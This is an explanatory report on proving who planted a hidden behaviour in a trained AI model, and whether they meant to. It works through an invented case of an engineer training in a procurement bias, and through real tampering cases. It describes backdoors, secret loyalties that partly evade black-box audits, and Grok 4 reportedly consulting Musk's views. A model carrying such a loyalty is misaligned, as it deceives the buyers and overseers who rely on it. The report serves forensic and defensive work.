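# Proving intent and attribution in legal cases over tampered AI models

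## What must be proved, and why a trained model makes it hard

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, billions of numbers that a company sets by running the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusting the numbers slightly each time. Nobody writes the weights by hand, but people choose what goes into the training process. A person with access to a company's training systems can give a model a hidden behaviour, which is something it does under certain conditions that the developer's users, testers and managers have not been told about.

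If a hidden behaviour costs someone money or breaks a law, a court may have to decide who put it there and whether that person meant to. The prosecutor has to prove this in a criminal case, and the plaintiff, who might be the AI company or one of its customers, has to prove it in a civil case. Courts have long inferred intent from indirect evidence, and they have dealt with programmers who rigged ordinary software. They have much less experience with trained models, which contain no readable list of their behaviours.

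In an invented case, a company called Larkfield sells a model that businesses and public bodies use to compare suppliers' bids. Helen Reeve, a Larkfield executive, owns part of a delivery firm. A buyer at a city transport office notices that the model ranks Reeve's firm above cheaper rivals with better records. When the buyer changes only the firm's name in the bid, the bid ranks lower. The model behaves normally on requests unrelated to purchasing.

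Larkfield's own inquiry finds that a training run was started from engineer Tom Ilves's account eleven weeks before release, using a new batch of example conversations about procurement. It also finds that the released model descends from that run. Ilves says the batch was routine work to improve answers about purchasing. Reeve says she knew nothing about it. The city overpaid for its deliveries and wants its money back, and a prosecutor has started asking questions.

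### How a model is made, and where an insider could change it

Larkfield's staff first collect web pages, books, computer code and, later, example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. They write code that feeds this data to the model, measures how far its output is from what they want, and adjusts the weights. They choose settings, such as how large each adjustment should be and how many times the model goes through the data. Then they start a training run, which is one execution of the code with those settings and data on a particular set of machines. During the run, the system saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment.

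A commercial model goes through many training runs. Pre-training uses a broad collection of text, and post-training uses smaller, more selected material to turn the result into a usable assistant. Staff then pick a checkpoint, test it and copy it to the machines that serve customers. A checkpoint's provenance is the record of which data, code, settings and people produced it.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) gives a small example of what such a record contains. Lamerton and Roger deliberately trained models to favour one politician, to test whether auditors could detect it. They started from existing checkpoints of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model, in three sizes, and trained on 60,237 synthetic conversations in batches of eight, for about 1.35 passes over the data. An investigator would want the same items for the Larkfield run (starting checkpoint,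 data, code and settings), plus the name of whoever launched it.

An insider could intervene at any of these stages. Someone who prepares data can add, remove or rewrite examples. Someone who maintains the code can change how it scores the model's answers, and someone who controls the settings can make one source of data count for more than another. An engineer with enough access could launch an extra run, or release a different checkpoint from the one that colleagues tested. In *AI Integrity*, a report on defending models against tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that poisoned pre-training or post-training data is the main route for tampering, and they give other routes lower priority. But their ranking covers foreign states and terrorist groups as well as insiders. An investigator at Larkfield should look beyond the data, because an employee has routes that an outsider lacks.

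### The four links of proof

To convict Ilves, the prosecutor has to establish four things:

1. The behaviour exists. The model really does favour Reeve's firm under the alleged conditions.
2. A particular change caused it, in this case the procurement batch.
3. A particular person made that change: Ilves, and nobody else using Ilves's account.
4. That person had the mental state that the offence requires.

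The case can fail at any of these points. Larkfield's experts might show that other companies' models rank the delivery firm just as highly, perhaps because the trade press has praised it for years, in which case there would be no hidden behaviour to explain. The preference might already appear in the checkpoint from before the run, which would make both the procurement batch and Ilves irrelevant. A colleague or an intruder might have used the account. Or Ilves might have done everything the prosecutor alleges, with the alleged effect, while believing that the batch was ordinary. Strong evidence on one point does not make up for a gap in another, so security footage of Ilves starting the run would not prove the case if the run did not affect the rankings.

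Small doubts about each link add up quickly. Suppose a judge thinks the behaviour 90 per cent likely to exist, and thinks each later link 90 per cent likely once the earlier ones are granted. The chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Courts do not multiply probabilities in this way; a judge tells the jury to consider each element of the offence separately. A single good piece of evidence, such as a message from Ilves to Reeve describing the batch and its purpose, can also make several links more likely at once. Without such evidence, the case may be unconvincing even if all four expert reports are fairly convincing.

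### Code that an expert can read, and weights that nobody can

In a case about ordinary malicious software, one exhibit often provides most of the proof. Suppose a disgruntled programmer writes a line of code that deletes the customer files if the date is later than 1 June and a certain name is missing from the payroll. An expert can show the jury the condition and the effect, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing that line by accident. Even when only the machine-readable version survives, a specialist can usually recover the instructions. The prosecutor still has to show who wrote the instructions.

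Larkfield's model contains no such line. Banerjee and Aarne explain that developers of conventional software write explicit instructions, whereas a model learns its behaviour from patterns in data, and poisoned examples may leave no obvious trace in the finished system. The preference for Reeve's firm comes from very many weights acting together, and no single one represents the firm.

Experts can still learn about the weights indirectly. They can send the model thousands of requests and count the answers, study the training data, or examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that further training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in the activations, and that fairly simple tools can use these biases to identify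 the subject. Such tools could help investigators, but in the Larkfield case they might establish only that someone had trained the model on procurement, which Ilves admits.

Models are also unpredictable, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for lawyers, distinguishes two ways. A model may respond differently to the same input, so a demonstration that worked in the laboratory can fail in front of the jury. It may also behave in ways its makers did not expect. Ilves can therefore argue that training did something he had not foreseen, a defence that the person who wrote the payroll line could hardly try.

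### From backdoor to secret loyalty

The hidden behaviour most like the payroll line is a backdoor, which is set off by a specific input called the trigger. The least like it is a secret loyalty, an undisclosed and deliberately instilled tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls that actor the principal and places secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model continuously assessing context. Action-space breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to actions the model selects to suit the situation. Larkfield's model would sit low on the action scale, because it only moves one firm up a list, and somewhat higher on the activation scale, because many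 differently worded requests produce the effect.

The position on these scales affects what a prosecutor can show. Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor for comparison, and it fired almost every time. Their models with a narrow loyalty, at all three sizes, showed the behaviour in about 70 per cent of the test conversations that should have produced it. They define such a loyalty as a measurable rise in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, occurring only when the activation condition is present. A prosecutor can therefore demonstrate a fixed-trigger backdoor with a test that anyone can repeat. Proving a loyalty means showing a difference between two rates, and an expert has to explain to the jury why the difference matters.

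A named beneficiary does help testers and investigators. Kwon and colleagues contrast secret loyalties with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broadly bad behaviour as a side effect. A secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, so testers can swap one name for another, as the city's buyer did, and investigators know where to start looking for a motive. But the beneficiary may have played no part in creating the loyalty, and perhaps nobody intended it. Kwon and colleagues point to a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, that consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described the behaviour as unintended.

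The term "secret loyalty" needs care in court for the same reason. Forethought says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has *intentionally* caused it to advance the principal's interests. An expert who tells the jury that Larkfield's model has a secret loyalty is also testifying that someone intended this, which is for the jury to decide. "Hidden behaviour" is safer until the prosecutor has proved intent.

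### What the person must have intended

American lawyers usually classify mental states using section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which defines four. The Code is a model for legislatures and has no legal force of its own. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, it aims to persuade legislatures to replace vague words such as "maliciously" with the four defined terms. Some did so, including New Jersey's, which enacted nearly the same text (New Jersey Revised Statutes, *General requirements of culpability*, 2022). In *Stated Culpability Requirements*, England (2022) regards these provisions as the part of the Code that has most influenced American criminal law.

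| Mental state | Test for a harmful result | What it would mean for Ilves |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Ilves wanted the model to steer buyers to Reeve's firm |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Ilves cared only about a bonus for finishing the batch, but knew what it would do to the rankings |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act | Ilves saw that the batch praised one firm again and again, realised what might follow, and used it anyway |
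| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to see it is a gross departure from reasonable care | Ilves never opened the batch, though any careful engineer would have |

Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. If a statute under the Code names no mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. Federal statutes mostly use their own terms. According to Just Security, most ordinary ones require that the defendant acted "knowingly", meaning that they were aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Some regulatory offences require that the defendant acted "willfully", meaning that they also knew the conduct was unlawful.

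Much of the argument over Ilves would concern the *Model Penal Code*'s distinction between the nature of a person's conduct and its result. Ilves meant to start the run and does not deny it, but that does not establish that he meant the rankings to change. With the payroll line, intending the conduct is nearly the same as intending the result, because nobody can intend to write an instruction to delete files without understanding that it deletes files. With a model, the edit is a batch of conversations, and the effect appears weeks later, after a process whose outcome engineers can predict only roughly. An honest mistake about the batch's contents would be a complete defence if it meant that Ilves lacked the required state of mind.

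Although a model's behaviour is unpredictable, the "practically certain" test is easier to meet when the model serves many customers. Suppose Ilves had tested the checkpoint and seen it favour Reeve's firm in 70 per cent of relevant requests. If the requests are independent, the chance that five of them all escape the effect is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. He would have known that the model was going to mislead some buyer, though not which one. The argument depends on showing that he ran the test or learned the result in some other way.

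Two further provisions of the Code rule out excuses that an engineer might try. The first covers deliberate ignorance. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. Ilves therefore could not claim ignorance if he strongly suspected what was in the batch and chose not to look. The second covers conditional purposes, and it seems to fit hidden behaviours well. Ilves might say that he intended nothing to happen unless a buyer compared bids that included one from Reeve's firm. A conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law aims to prevent, and a condition that only selects the victims does not remove that harm.

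A prosecutor who cannot prove knowledge may also struggle to prove recklessness, given the record of cases against makers of technology. Just Security recounts that an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the Pinto's fuel tank, and that Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging the company whose self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The guide also quotes a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, who said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". All of this concerns people who did not want to cause the harm, so it would not help an engineer if a prosecutor can show that he or she wanted the result. But it suggests that the case against Ilves would be weak if the evidence supports only carelessness.

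Reeve profits from the behaviour, but profit alone does not make her an accomplice. As Just Security explains, aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act and the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and conspiracy requires knowingly joining an agreement to commit it. The guide compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a website for prostitution advertisements, rewrote the advertisements to get them past moderation, and several of its officers pleaded guilty or were convicted by juries. FedEx gave illegal online pharmacies the same delivery service as everyone else, and the government dropped its case four days into the trial. For Reeve, the equivalent of rewriting the advertisements would be something like supplying the batch or telling Ilves what it should achieve.

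The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. A US prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the plaintiff in most civil cases need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. If a judge is about 75 per cent sure that Ilves knew what the batch would do, that is enough for the city to prove the point in a civil case but not for the prosecutor to prove it in a criminal one.

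Instead of pursuing Ilves, the city could sue Larkfield for supplying a product that did not do what the contract promised. That claim may not require the city to identify a culprit or prove intent. Convicting Larkfield of a crime would be harder because Ilves, if he is guilty, acted for Reeve. Under a 1909 Supreme Court decision that Just Security describes, a corporation is liable for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the corporation.

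### The nearest real cases

As of early December 2026, searches in English and Chinese found no public prosecution or lawsuit over a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model. This report therefore relies on the closest cases, which differ from Larkfield's in important ways.

Several recent American cases involve AI companies but concern wrongs other than tampering with a model. Two are described in Justice Department releases. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* concerns the theft of AI secrets, and *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) concerns an employee accused of eavesdropping. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports on the state's suit, which alleges that OpenAI failed to stop its AI agents from hacking another firm and deceived the public about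 it. The suit does not allege that anyone trained the agents to hack.

Two Chinese cases come closer because both concern damage to a company's AI development. ByteDance sued a former intern over alleged sabotage of model training, and a Beijing engineer was convicted for deleting another department's models and training data (张 and 张, 2026, *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑*). Neither case involves a finished model with a hidden behaviour.

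The nearest American case concerns Jian Wu, who built models to forecast share prices at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm. According to the Justice Department's September 2025 announcement, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, Wu waited until the firm had approved and released his models, then secretly changed their parameters, the numbers that govern their forecasts. The firm, believing the models were better than they were, awarded him about $23 million for the year. The securities regulator, the SEC, sued him the same day. Its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he altered at least fourteen models, that the changes made them largely copy the forecasts of others at the firm, and that clients lost $165 million or more. The criminal and civil cases rest on the same alleged conduct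 but have different standards of proof. The allegations remain unproven, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Wu's answer to the accusations resembles the one Ilves would give. In a December 2023 court filing quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), he said that researchers who had designed models commonly changed them without asking for approval, and he blamed any losses on the firm's weak controls. That defence leaves the edits largely undisputed and contests what they meant. ThinkAdvisor also reports the SEC's finding that Two Sigma took four years to address staff warnings that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of model parameters. That access would matter a good deal if Wu ever denied making the changes himself.

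The prosecutors have one advantage over anyone investigating Larkfield. Wu allegedly altered the parameters directly, so an expert can restore the old values and compare the forecasts without a training run. But the comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the old values, and the Justice Department alleges that when the firm uncovered the scheme, Wu changed the parameters again to hide what he had done.

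## Securing checkpoints, data and logs as evidence

Larkfield's investigators also need trustworthy copies of the model from before and after the suspected change. Staff could lose these accidentally, because training systems commonly delete old checkpoints and logs on a schedule to free space. In the Hot Lotto fraud, in which an insider rigged several American state lotteries, prosecutors at first had to work without the tampered software, but later had it.

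### The Hot Lotto case

Eddie Tipton worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association and wrote the program that drew winning numbers on the computers it supplied to state lotteries. In December 2010 somebody bought a Hot Lotto ticket at a Des Moines convenience store, and six days later it won $16.5 million. Nobody tried to claim the prize for more than ten months. Lawyers for a trust in Belize then presented the ticket, but they withdrew the claim in January 2012 without naming the buyer. Investigators released the shop's video of the purchase in October 2014, and people who knew Tipton recognised him, mostly by his voice.

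By then the association had retired and wiped both computers it was using in December 2010, which was ordinary practice according to the Iowa Supreme Court's opinion in FindLaw's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*. The state therefore had to prove tampering without any tampered code. Its witnesses said that Tipton had full control of the machines on 20 November 2010, when he went in to change their clocks, and that the room's security camera recorded only about one second of each minute that day. They also said he knew about rootkits, which are hidden programs that alter how a computer works. The ticket's buyer had played two sets of numbers. Staff tossed a coin before each draw to choose between the two computers, so anyone who had rigged both would have needed two sets.

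A jury convicted Tipton in 2015 of tampering and of trying to redeem the ticket fraudulently. In *State of Iowa vs. Eddie Tipton*, Judge Vaitheswaran (2016), writing for the state's court of appeals, upheld the tampering conviction on this circumstantial evidence and noted that the wiping had prevented the discovery of any malware. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned both convictions in June 2017 for reasons unrelated to the missing code. It dismissed the tampering charge because the state had filed it too late, after delays that investigators could not explain, such as taking a year and nine months to interview the man who first claimed the ticket. It sent the ticket fraud charge back because the instructions had allowed the jury to convict on acts outside the time limit, though it thought the evidence on that charge was strong enough for a jury to convict.

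That view of the evidence depended heavily on the ticket. A man who writes a lottery's program and then buys the winning ticket is very unlikely to have an innocent explanation, so a jury could infer the method. The investigators at Larkfield have no evidence that strong. A model might rank Reeve's firm highly for several innocent reasons, and without the checkpoints it would be hard to tell which one was correct.

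Investigators found the code in Wisconsin. The state's lottery had received three of the association's machines in 2004, retired them in 2013 and locked them in storage, where a state agent collected them in September 2015. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), a consultant, Herb Delahanty, found an altered file on them that replaced the random numbers with predictable ones if the draw fell on day 147, 327 or 363 of the year, on a Wednesday or Saturday, and after 8 p.m. Four past draws met all three conditions. Delahanty recreated them on the original machines and got the same numbers the lottery had drawn, including those that won a 2007 jackpot for Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes. The file also differed from the one that the association would have submitted for outside checking. Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot-rigging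 scandal* reported that prosecutors had no digital evidence before this discovery, because the other computers Tipton had worked on no longer existed or no longer held their data.

The recovered code suggests that the Iowa jury convicted Tipton on the wrong theory of how he rigged the draw. The jury instructions required a finding that he tampered with a computer on 20 November 2010, and the prosecutors' theory was that he installed a rootkit, perhaps from a thumb drive. But the Hot Lotto draw was on Wednesday 29 December 2010, day 363 of the year. Rhodes told investigators that, by Tipton's account, the altered code would spread whenever somebody copied the software to another machine. If the Iowa computers already had it, Tipton did not need to touch them that November. Without the original software, a prosecutor can apparently identify the right person and still charge an act that never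 happened.

Tipton pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to theft and one computer crime, according to WIBA's *Ex-worker accused of rigging lottery pleads guilty to theft* (2017). Later that month he pleaded guilty in Iowa to ongoing criminal conduct. He told the judge that he had written code that let him predict winning numbers, but had thought of it as using a loophole and had not believed it was illegal (quoted in CBS News' *Mastermind Of Lottery Fraud Admits He Rigged Jackpots*). Prosecutors had already agreed to give up the first conviction whatever the Supreme Court decided, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. Besides the code, Tipton faced pressure from Rhodes, who had started talking to investigators a month before Delahanty submitted his findings. *Imprisoned lottery computer tech seeks to overturn sentence* (Pitt, 2021) reports that Tipton,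 by then serving 25 years, sued Iowa and claimed he had been pressured into pleading guilty to crimes he did not commit. He left prison on parole in July 2022, according to The Gazette's *Eddie Tipton, convicted in Iowa lottery-rigging scheme, is paroled*.

### The first days of an investigation

Before it confronts anyone, Larkfield should suspend automatic deletion of checkpoints, logs, backups and messages, starting with whatever will expire soonest. The suspicious run took place eleven weeks before release, so some login records may already be close to their deletion date. Outside suppliers, such as the company's cloud provider, have their own deletion schedules and need a written request to preserve the data they hold.

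The next step is to remove the suspect's access. Jian Wu, the Two Sigma researcher, allegedly changed his models' parameters again after the firm had found him out. Administrators should disable Ilves's accounts but not delete them, because deleting an account can also delete its files and messages. They should also look for access keys, shared accounts and scheduled jobs that would keep working after he is locked out. Reeve is an executive and could tell staff to delete evidence, so she should lose any authority over the inquiry as well as her access. Somebody also has to collect Ilves's and Reeve's laptops before the IT department wipes them for reuse.

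Two people should then list every existing file with its location, size, owner and last modification time. They should do this before copying anything, so that the list shows which records were already missing and can be used to identify any that disappear later.

Staff next copy the files, using read-only access and storage that does not allow overwriting. They hash each original file and its copy, and the two hashes should match. A large checkpoint usually consists of many files, so this produces a long list of hashes, which the people who made it should date and sign. If two hashes differ, they should record the mismatch before copying the file again, because an unrecorded correction would look bad in cross-examination.

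One full copy then goes to an independent custodian, such as a forensic firm that neither Larkfield nor the suspects control. For each access, the custodian logs the person's name, the time, the purpose and any data that left storage. Experts for either side work on additional copies.

### What to keep

Investigators should be able to test the model at different moments, repeat the training run and find out who did what, and each of these tasks requires different records.

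| Record | What it can help prove |
|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints | Whether the preference for Reeve's firm existed before the run, and roughly when it appeared |
| Optimizer state (running values that the training code keeps for each weight) | What would have happened next, because an expert can resume the run from that point |
| Training data, in the order used | Which examples the model saw and when, and whether somebody edited the batch after review |
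| Code and container images (packaged copies of the software a run used) | Whether the code did anything its documentation leaves out |
| Settings | How much weight the run gave to the procurement batch |
| Job and login logs | Which account launched the run, when, and from which machine |
| Review records | Who approved the batch, and what Ilves told them about it |
| Chat and AI-assistant histories | What people said the batch was for, and who asked for it |

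Investigators can easily overlook the AI-assistant histories. An engineer who wants several thousand example conversations may well ask a model to write them, and those instructions could be the closest thing to a written statement of purpose. They may also be stored on another company's servers. Investigators should also keep the exact version of the model that served customers and any standing instructions that Larkfield added to each request, since the preference might come from those instructions rather than the weights.

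Most of these records are small. The 60,237 conversations that Lamerton and Roger used would take up a few hundred megabytes at a few kilobytes each. Checkpoints are much larger. Suppose Larkfield's model has 400 billion parameters, or weights. A full checkpoint needs about 14 bytes for each, or about 5.6 terabytes in total: 2 bytes for the weight, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of two optimizer values.

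400 billion × 14 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

200 checkpoints × 5.6 terabytes = 1,120 terabytes, or 1.12 petabytes

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing all 200 would cost $22,400 a month, or about $270,000 a year. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford that. Moving the files may be harder, because transferring 1.12 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than ten days. It may be better to lock the files where they are, give the custodian sole control of the lock, and move them later.

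If Larkfield cannot keep everything, it should keep full checkpoints from the start and end of the suspicious run, the released version, and a few from points where the data changed. For the others it could keep only the 2-byte weights, at 0.8 terabytes each. Ten full checkpoints and 190 reduced ones would take 56 + 152 = 208 terabytes, less than a fifth of the total. Experts could still test how the reduced checkpoints behave, but could not use them to continue training as the original run would have.

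Any such selection is risky because investigators may not yet know where to look. If the preference turns out to come from an earlier run, the missing optimizer states might have helped clear Ilves. Larkfield should delete nothing until experts for both sides have agreed on a selection or a court has approved one.

### What a matching hash proves

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. If the custodian's copy at trial has the same hash that staff recorded on the first day, the court can be confident that nobody altered the file in between.

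But the match does not show that the file was unaltered when it was first hashed. If Ilves had removed the passages praising Reeve's firm from the procurement batch a week earlier, Larkfield would have perfectly preserved the altered version. The evidence is most vulnerable to tampering between the suspicious act and the first hash, so investigators need other sources for that period, such as an old backup or a cloud provider's record of when each file last changed. If the company already used digital signatures and outside timestamps, the first reliable hash may date from the run itself.

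Tipton's case shows two further limits. An engineer at the lottery association testified that its routine hash check on the drawing program would not detect a rootkit. A hash covers only the files that somebody chose to hash, and a rootkit can sit elsewhere on the machine. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice, Rhodes said Tipton had told him about compiling the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and still slipping in an altered file with the same size and checksum as the genuine one. Rhodes was an accomplice repeating a second-hand story, and Delahanty found that the two files were different. Both accounts could be true, because a skilled programmer can deliberately make a different file match a simple checksum. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to make that infeasible.

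A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Companies often convert a model's weights to a more compact format before serving it to customers, which changes the file's hash. An expert who finds that the released model does not match the last checkpoint should repeat the conversion and compare the results before accusing anyone.

### Getting the records admitted

In a US federal court, the party offering an item as evidence must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Open Casebook's *Article IX* reproduces, requires only enough evidence "to support a finding" of this. A reasonable jury must be able to conclude that the file is Larkfield's checkpoint, but the judge does not have to be convinced. Testimony from the engineer who copied the file would often be enough.

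Two further rules can spare that engineer from testifying in court. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, which would include Larkfield's job and login logs. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* quotes the rule, which requires a qualified person to certify in writing that the system produces an accurate result. Joseph notes in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that the certificate does not need the usual foundation for business records. Rule 902(14) covers copied data and would fit the checkpoints. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the copy must have the same hash as the original, and the certificate largely removes the need to pay a forensic expert to testify about the copying.

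According to the rule text at Counsel Stack, the party offering such a record must give reasonable written notice before trial and make the record and certificate available for inspection, so that the other side has a chance to object. Ilves's lawyers might ask, for example, whether a logging system produces accurate results if several engineers could edit its entries. They could still object that a record is irrelevant or hearsay, because the certificate settles only authenticity.

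Parties may soon need stronger proof that chat messages and voice recordings are authentic. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) discusses a possible rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which the committee was still considering in May. If an opponent gave the court enough reason to suspect a fake, the party offering the item would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. A recording in which Reeve tells Ilves what the batch should achieve would be an obvious one to challenge.

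### Gaps in the chain of custody

A gap in custody usually weakens evidence without excluding it, because Rule 901(a) sets a low standard for authentication. The judge should exclude an item if the gap leaves a jury with no reasonable basis for finding that the item is what the party offering it claims. Suppose somebody finds a drive marked "final checkpoint" in a desk at Larkfield. It has no hash, and nobody can say which run it came from. Unless an expert can connect its contents to a known run, the drive proves nothing about the released model and the judge should exclude it.

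Now suppose the checkpoint sat for four days in a folder that Ilves could still edit. If its hash matches that of a backup made before then, the four days hardly matter. If there is no backup but the storage system's log shows no changes, the judge would probably admit the checkpoint and let the defence challenge the log. That challenge would help the defence more in a criminal trial, where the standard of proof is higher, than in the city's civil claim.

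The Wisconsin machines had gaps of this sort. For the two years in storage, the complaint relies on a lottery official's statement that, to the best of her knowledge, nobody had touched them. They had also stayed in service for almost three years after the last rigged draw, and Tipton sometimes had remote access to them. A defence lawyer could have suggested somebody else had planted the code, though the guilty plea meant no jury heard the argument. The best reply would have been Delahanty's test, in which the code, given only facts about the draw and the machine, reproduced numbers the lottery had published years earlier.

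Larkfield's experts could try something similar. The city presumably kept the rankings it received, so the experts could run the same bids through the preserved checkpoint, with random variation turned off, and compare the rankings. The match may not be exact, since the original answers may have included some randomness and different hardware can produce small differences. Still, close agreement over hundreds of bids would be good evidence that the city used this model, even if the custody log had a gap.

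### When the records are gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records lost in civil cases. Under the text in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, a court can act only if a party lost information that it should have preserved for current or anticipated litigation. The party must have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, and it must be impossible to restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm.

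The National Law Review explains that, since amendments in 2015, a court may impose the harshest sanctions for missing records only if the party that failed to keep them intended to deprive its opponent of them, and even gross negligence is not enough. These sanctions include dismissing the case and telling the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to that party. *Amended Rule 37(e)* adds that intent alone does not justify a harsh sanction.

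Say the city complains in March, and in April a clean-up job deletes the intermediate checkpoints because nobody told the infrastructure team to stop it. Larkfield probably failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. The judge might let the city tell the jury about the loss, or make Larkfield pay for experiments that partly replace the checkpoints, but could not tell the jury to presume that the lost checkpoints would have proved the city's case. If Reeve ordered the deletion to protect herself, the judge could go much further, although Larkfield would argue that her intent was not the company's. In a criminal investigation, destroying the records could itself be a crime.

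The rule doesn't cover records lost before anyone expects a lawsuit. The lottery association seems to have wiped its computers in 2011 or earlier, and nobody tried to claim the jackpot until November 2011. A hidden behaviour in a model could easily go unnoticed for longer than a company keeps its checkpoints.

### When the company holds the evidence

Larkfield has conflicting interests in the case. As Ilves's victim, it would like to show that one dishonest engineer did everything. As a possible defendant in the city's lawsuit, it would prefer to find no hidden behaviour. It also holds nearly all the evidence and decides what to keep, at least in the first week. Ilves's lawyers can therefore accuse it of keeping only the evidence against him, and the city can accuse it of losing any evidence against management.

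The lottery association was in much the same position. It had employed Tipton, supplied the machines and wiped the most important ones, and several of its current or former staff testified at the trial. CBS News reported that the association also faced a consumer fraud lawsuit over the scandal.

An outside custodian helps with this, provided that Larkfield hands over everything on the original list and explains anything missing. The company should also give the list of hashes to the prosecutor, the city and Ilves's lawyers as early as it can, so that any later substitution is easy to spot. This wouldn't expose a trade secret, because nobody can learn anything useful about the weights from the hashes. Experts can examine the model itself in a secure room, under a court order that limits what they may take away.

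But a custodian can protect only what it receives, so a prosecutor should also look for copies that Larkfield never controlled. Wisconsin's investigators got the rigged code from a customer's locked storage after the association had wiped its own machines in Iowa. For Larkfield, the equivalents might be the cloud provider's logs, the rankings saved by the city and other buyers, or the original files still held by a customer that runs the model on its own computers.

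## Showing that the hidden behaviour exists

The city's buyer changed the name on one bid and got a different answer from the model. That was a good reason to investigate, but it would not prove much in court. The bid might have been unusual, or the answer might have changed by chance. Larkfield's experts need a test that covers many bids and that the defence can repeat.

The auditors only have to check one claim, because the buyer has already named a suspected beneficiary and a suspected trigger for the hidden behaviour. Auditors who have to discover the claim themselves often fail.

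### Setting up the test

The experts first use the hashes or the city's saved rankings to confirm that they are testing the checkpoint that served the city. Then they record whatever else affects an answer, including Larkfield's standing instructions (the system prompt). In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours to test auditing methods. They trained half of them on documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4. Those models showed the behaviour when the system prompt told them they were PRISM-4, so a tester who left out that line could have missed it.

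The experts also record the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random each answer is. They should use the settings that applied to the city's requests, and note the software version and whether the model could search the web.

Next, the experts write down the test before running it. The protocol gives the exact claim, the number of prompts, how graders will score the answers, the statistical test, and what result would count against the claim. Otherwise an expert could try twenty versions and report only the one that worked. If the experts hash the protocol and deposit it with the custodian, they can later show that they did not change it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) followed this order with a method for reading a backdoor's trigger out of a model's weights, fixing the rule in writing before building new backdoors to try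 it on.

The prompts should come in matched versions that differ only in the suspected condition. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to have biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, and compared their answers to medical exam questions that differed only in whether the patient had the relevant feature. Larkfield's experts can put the name of Reeve's firm on one bid in a set, then replace it with the name of a comparable firm, keeping the price, delivery record and position in the list the same. They should use several comparison names, in case one of those firms has a bad reputation.

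Some prompts should also test whether the model favours Reeve's firm in particular. Lamerton and Roger tested their models on conversations that met the activation condition but named a different politician. The main models, which they had trained on counter-examples as well as examples, misfired in at most 1 of 100. A model they trained without counter-examples misfired in 19 of 100, mostly for politicians who resembled the intended one. If Larkfield's model favours every small regional courier, that is much weaker evidence against Reeve.

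The experts should run the same prompts on a model that nobody suspects, such as an earlier checkpoint. Lamerton and Roger also told an automated auditor the politician and the condition, then had it question their models. The smallest model showed loyal-looking behaviour in 40 per cent of 20 conversations after it was trained to be loyal, but in 70 per cent before that training. A transcript that looks damning may therefore show only how any model would respond to such leading prompts.

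A program can grade rankings, but somebody has to judge whether the model's written advice favours a firm. That person should not know which version of the prompt produced the answer, and staff can first replace the firms' names with codes. Researchers often use another language model as the grader, which is quick but needs checking. Lamerton and Roger's grader agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations. In the other five, it reported loyal behaviour that the human did not see. Errors like these tend to shrink the measured difference if they affect both groups of answers equally, but a grader who knows which answers are expected to show favouritism can create a difference that isn't there.

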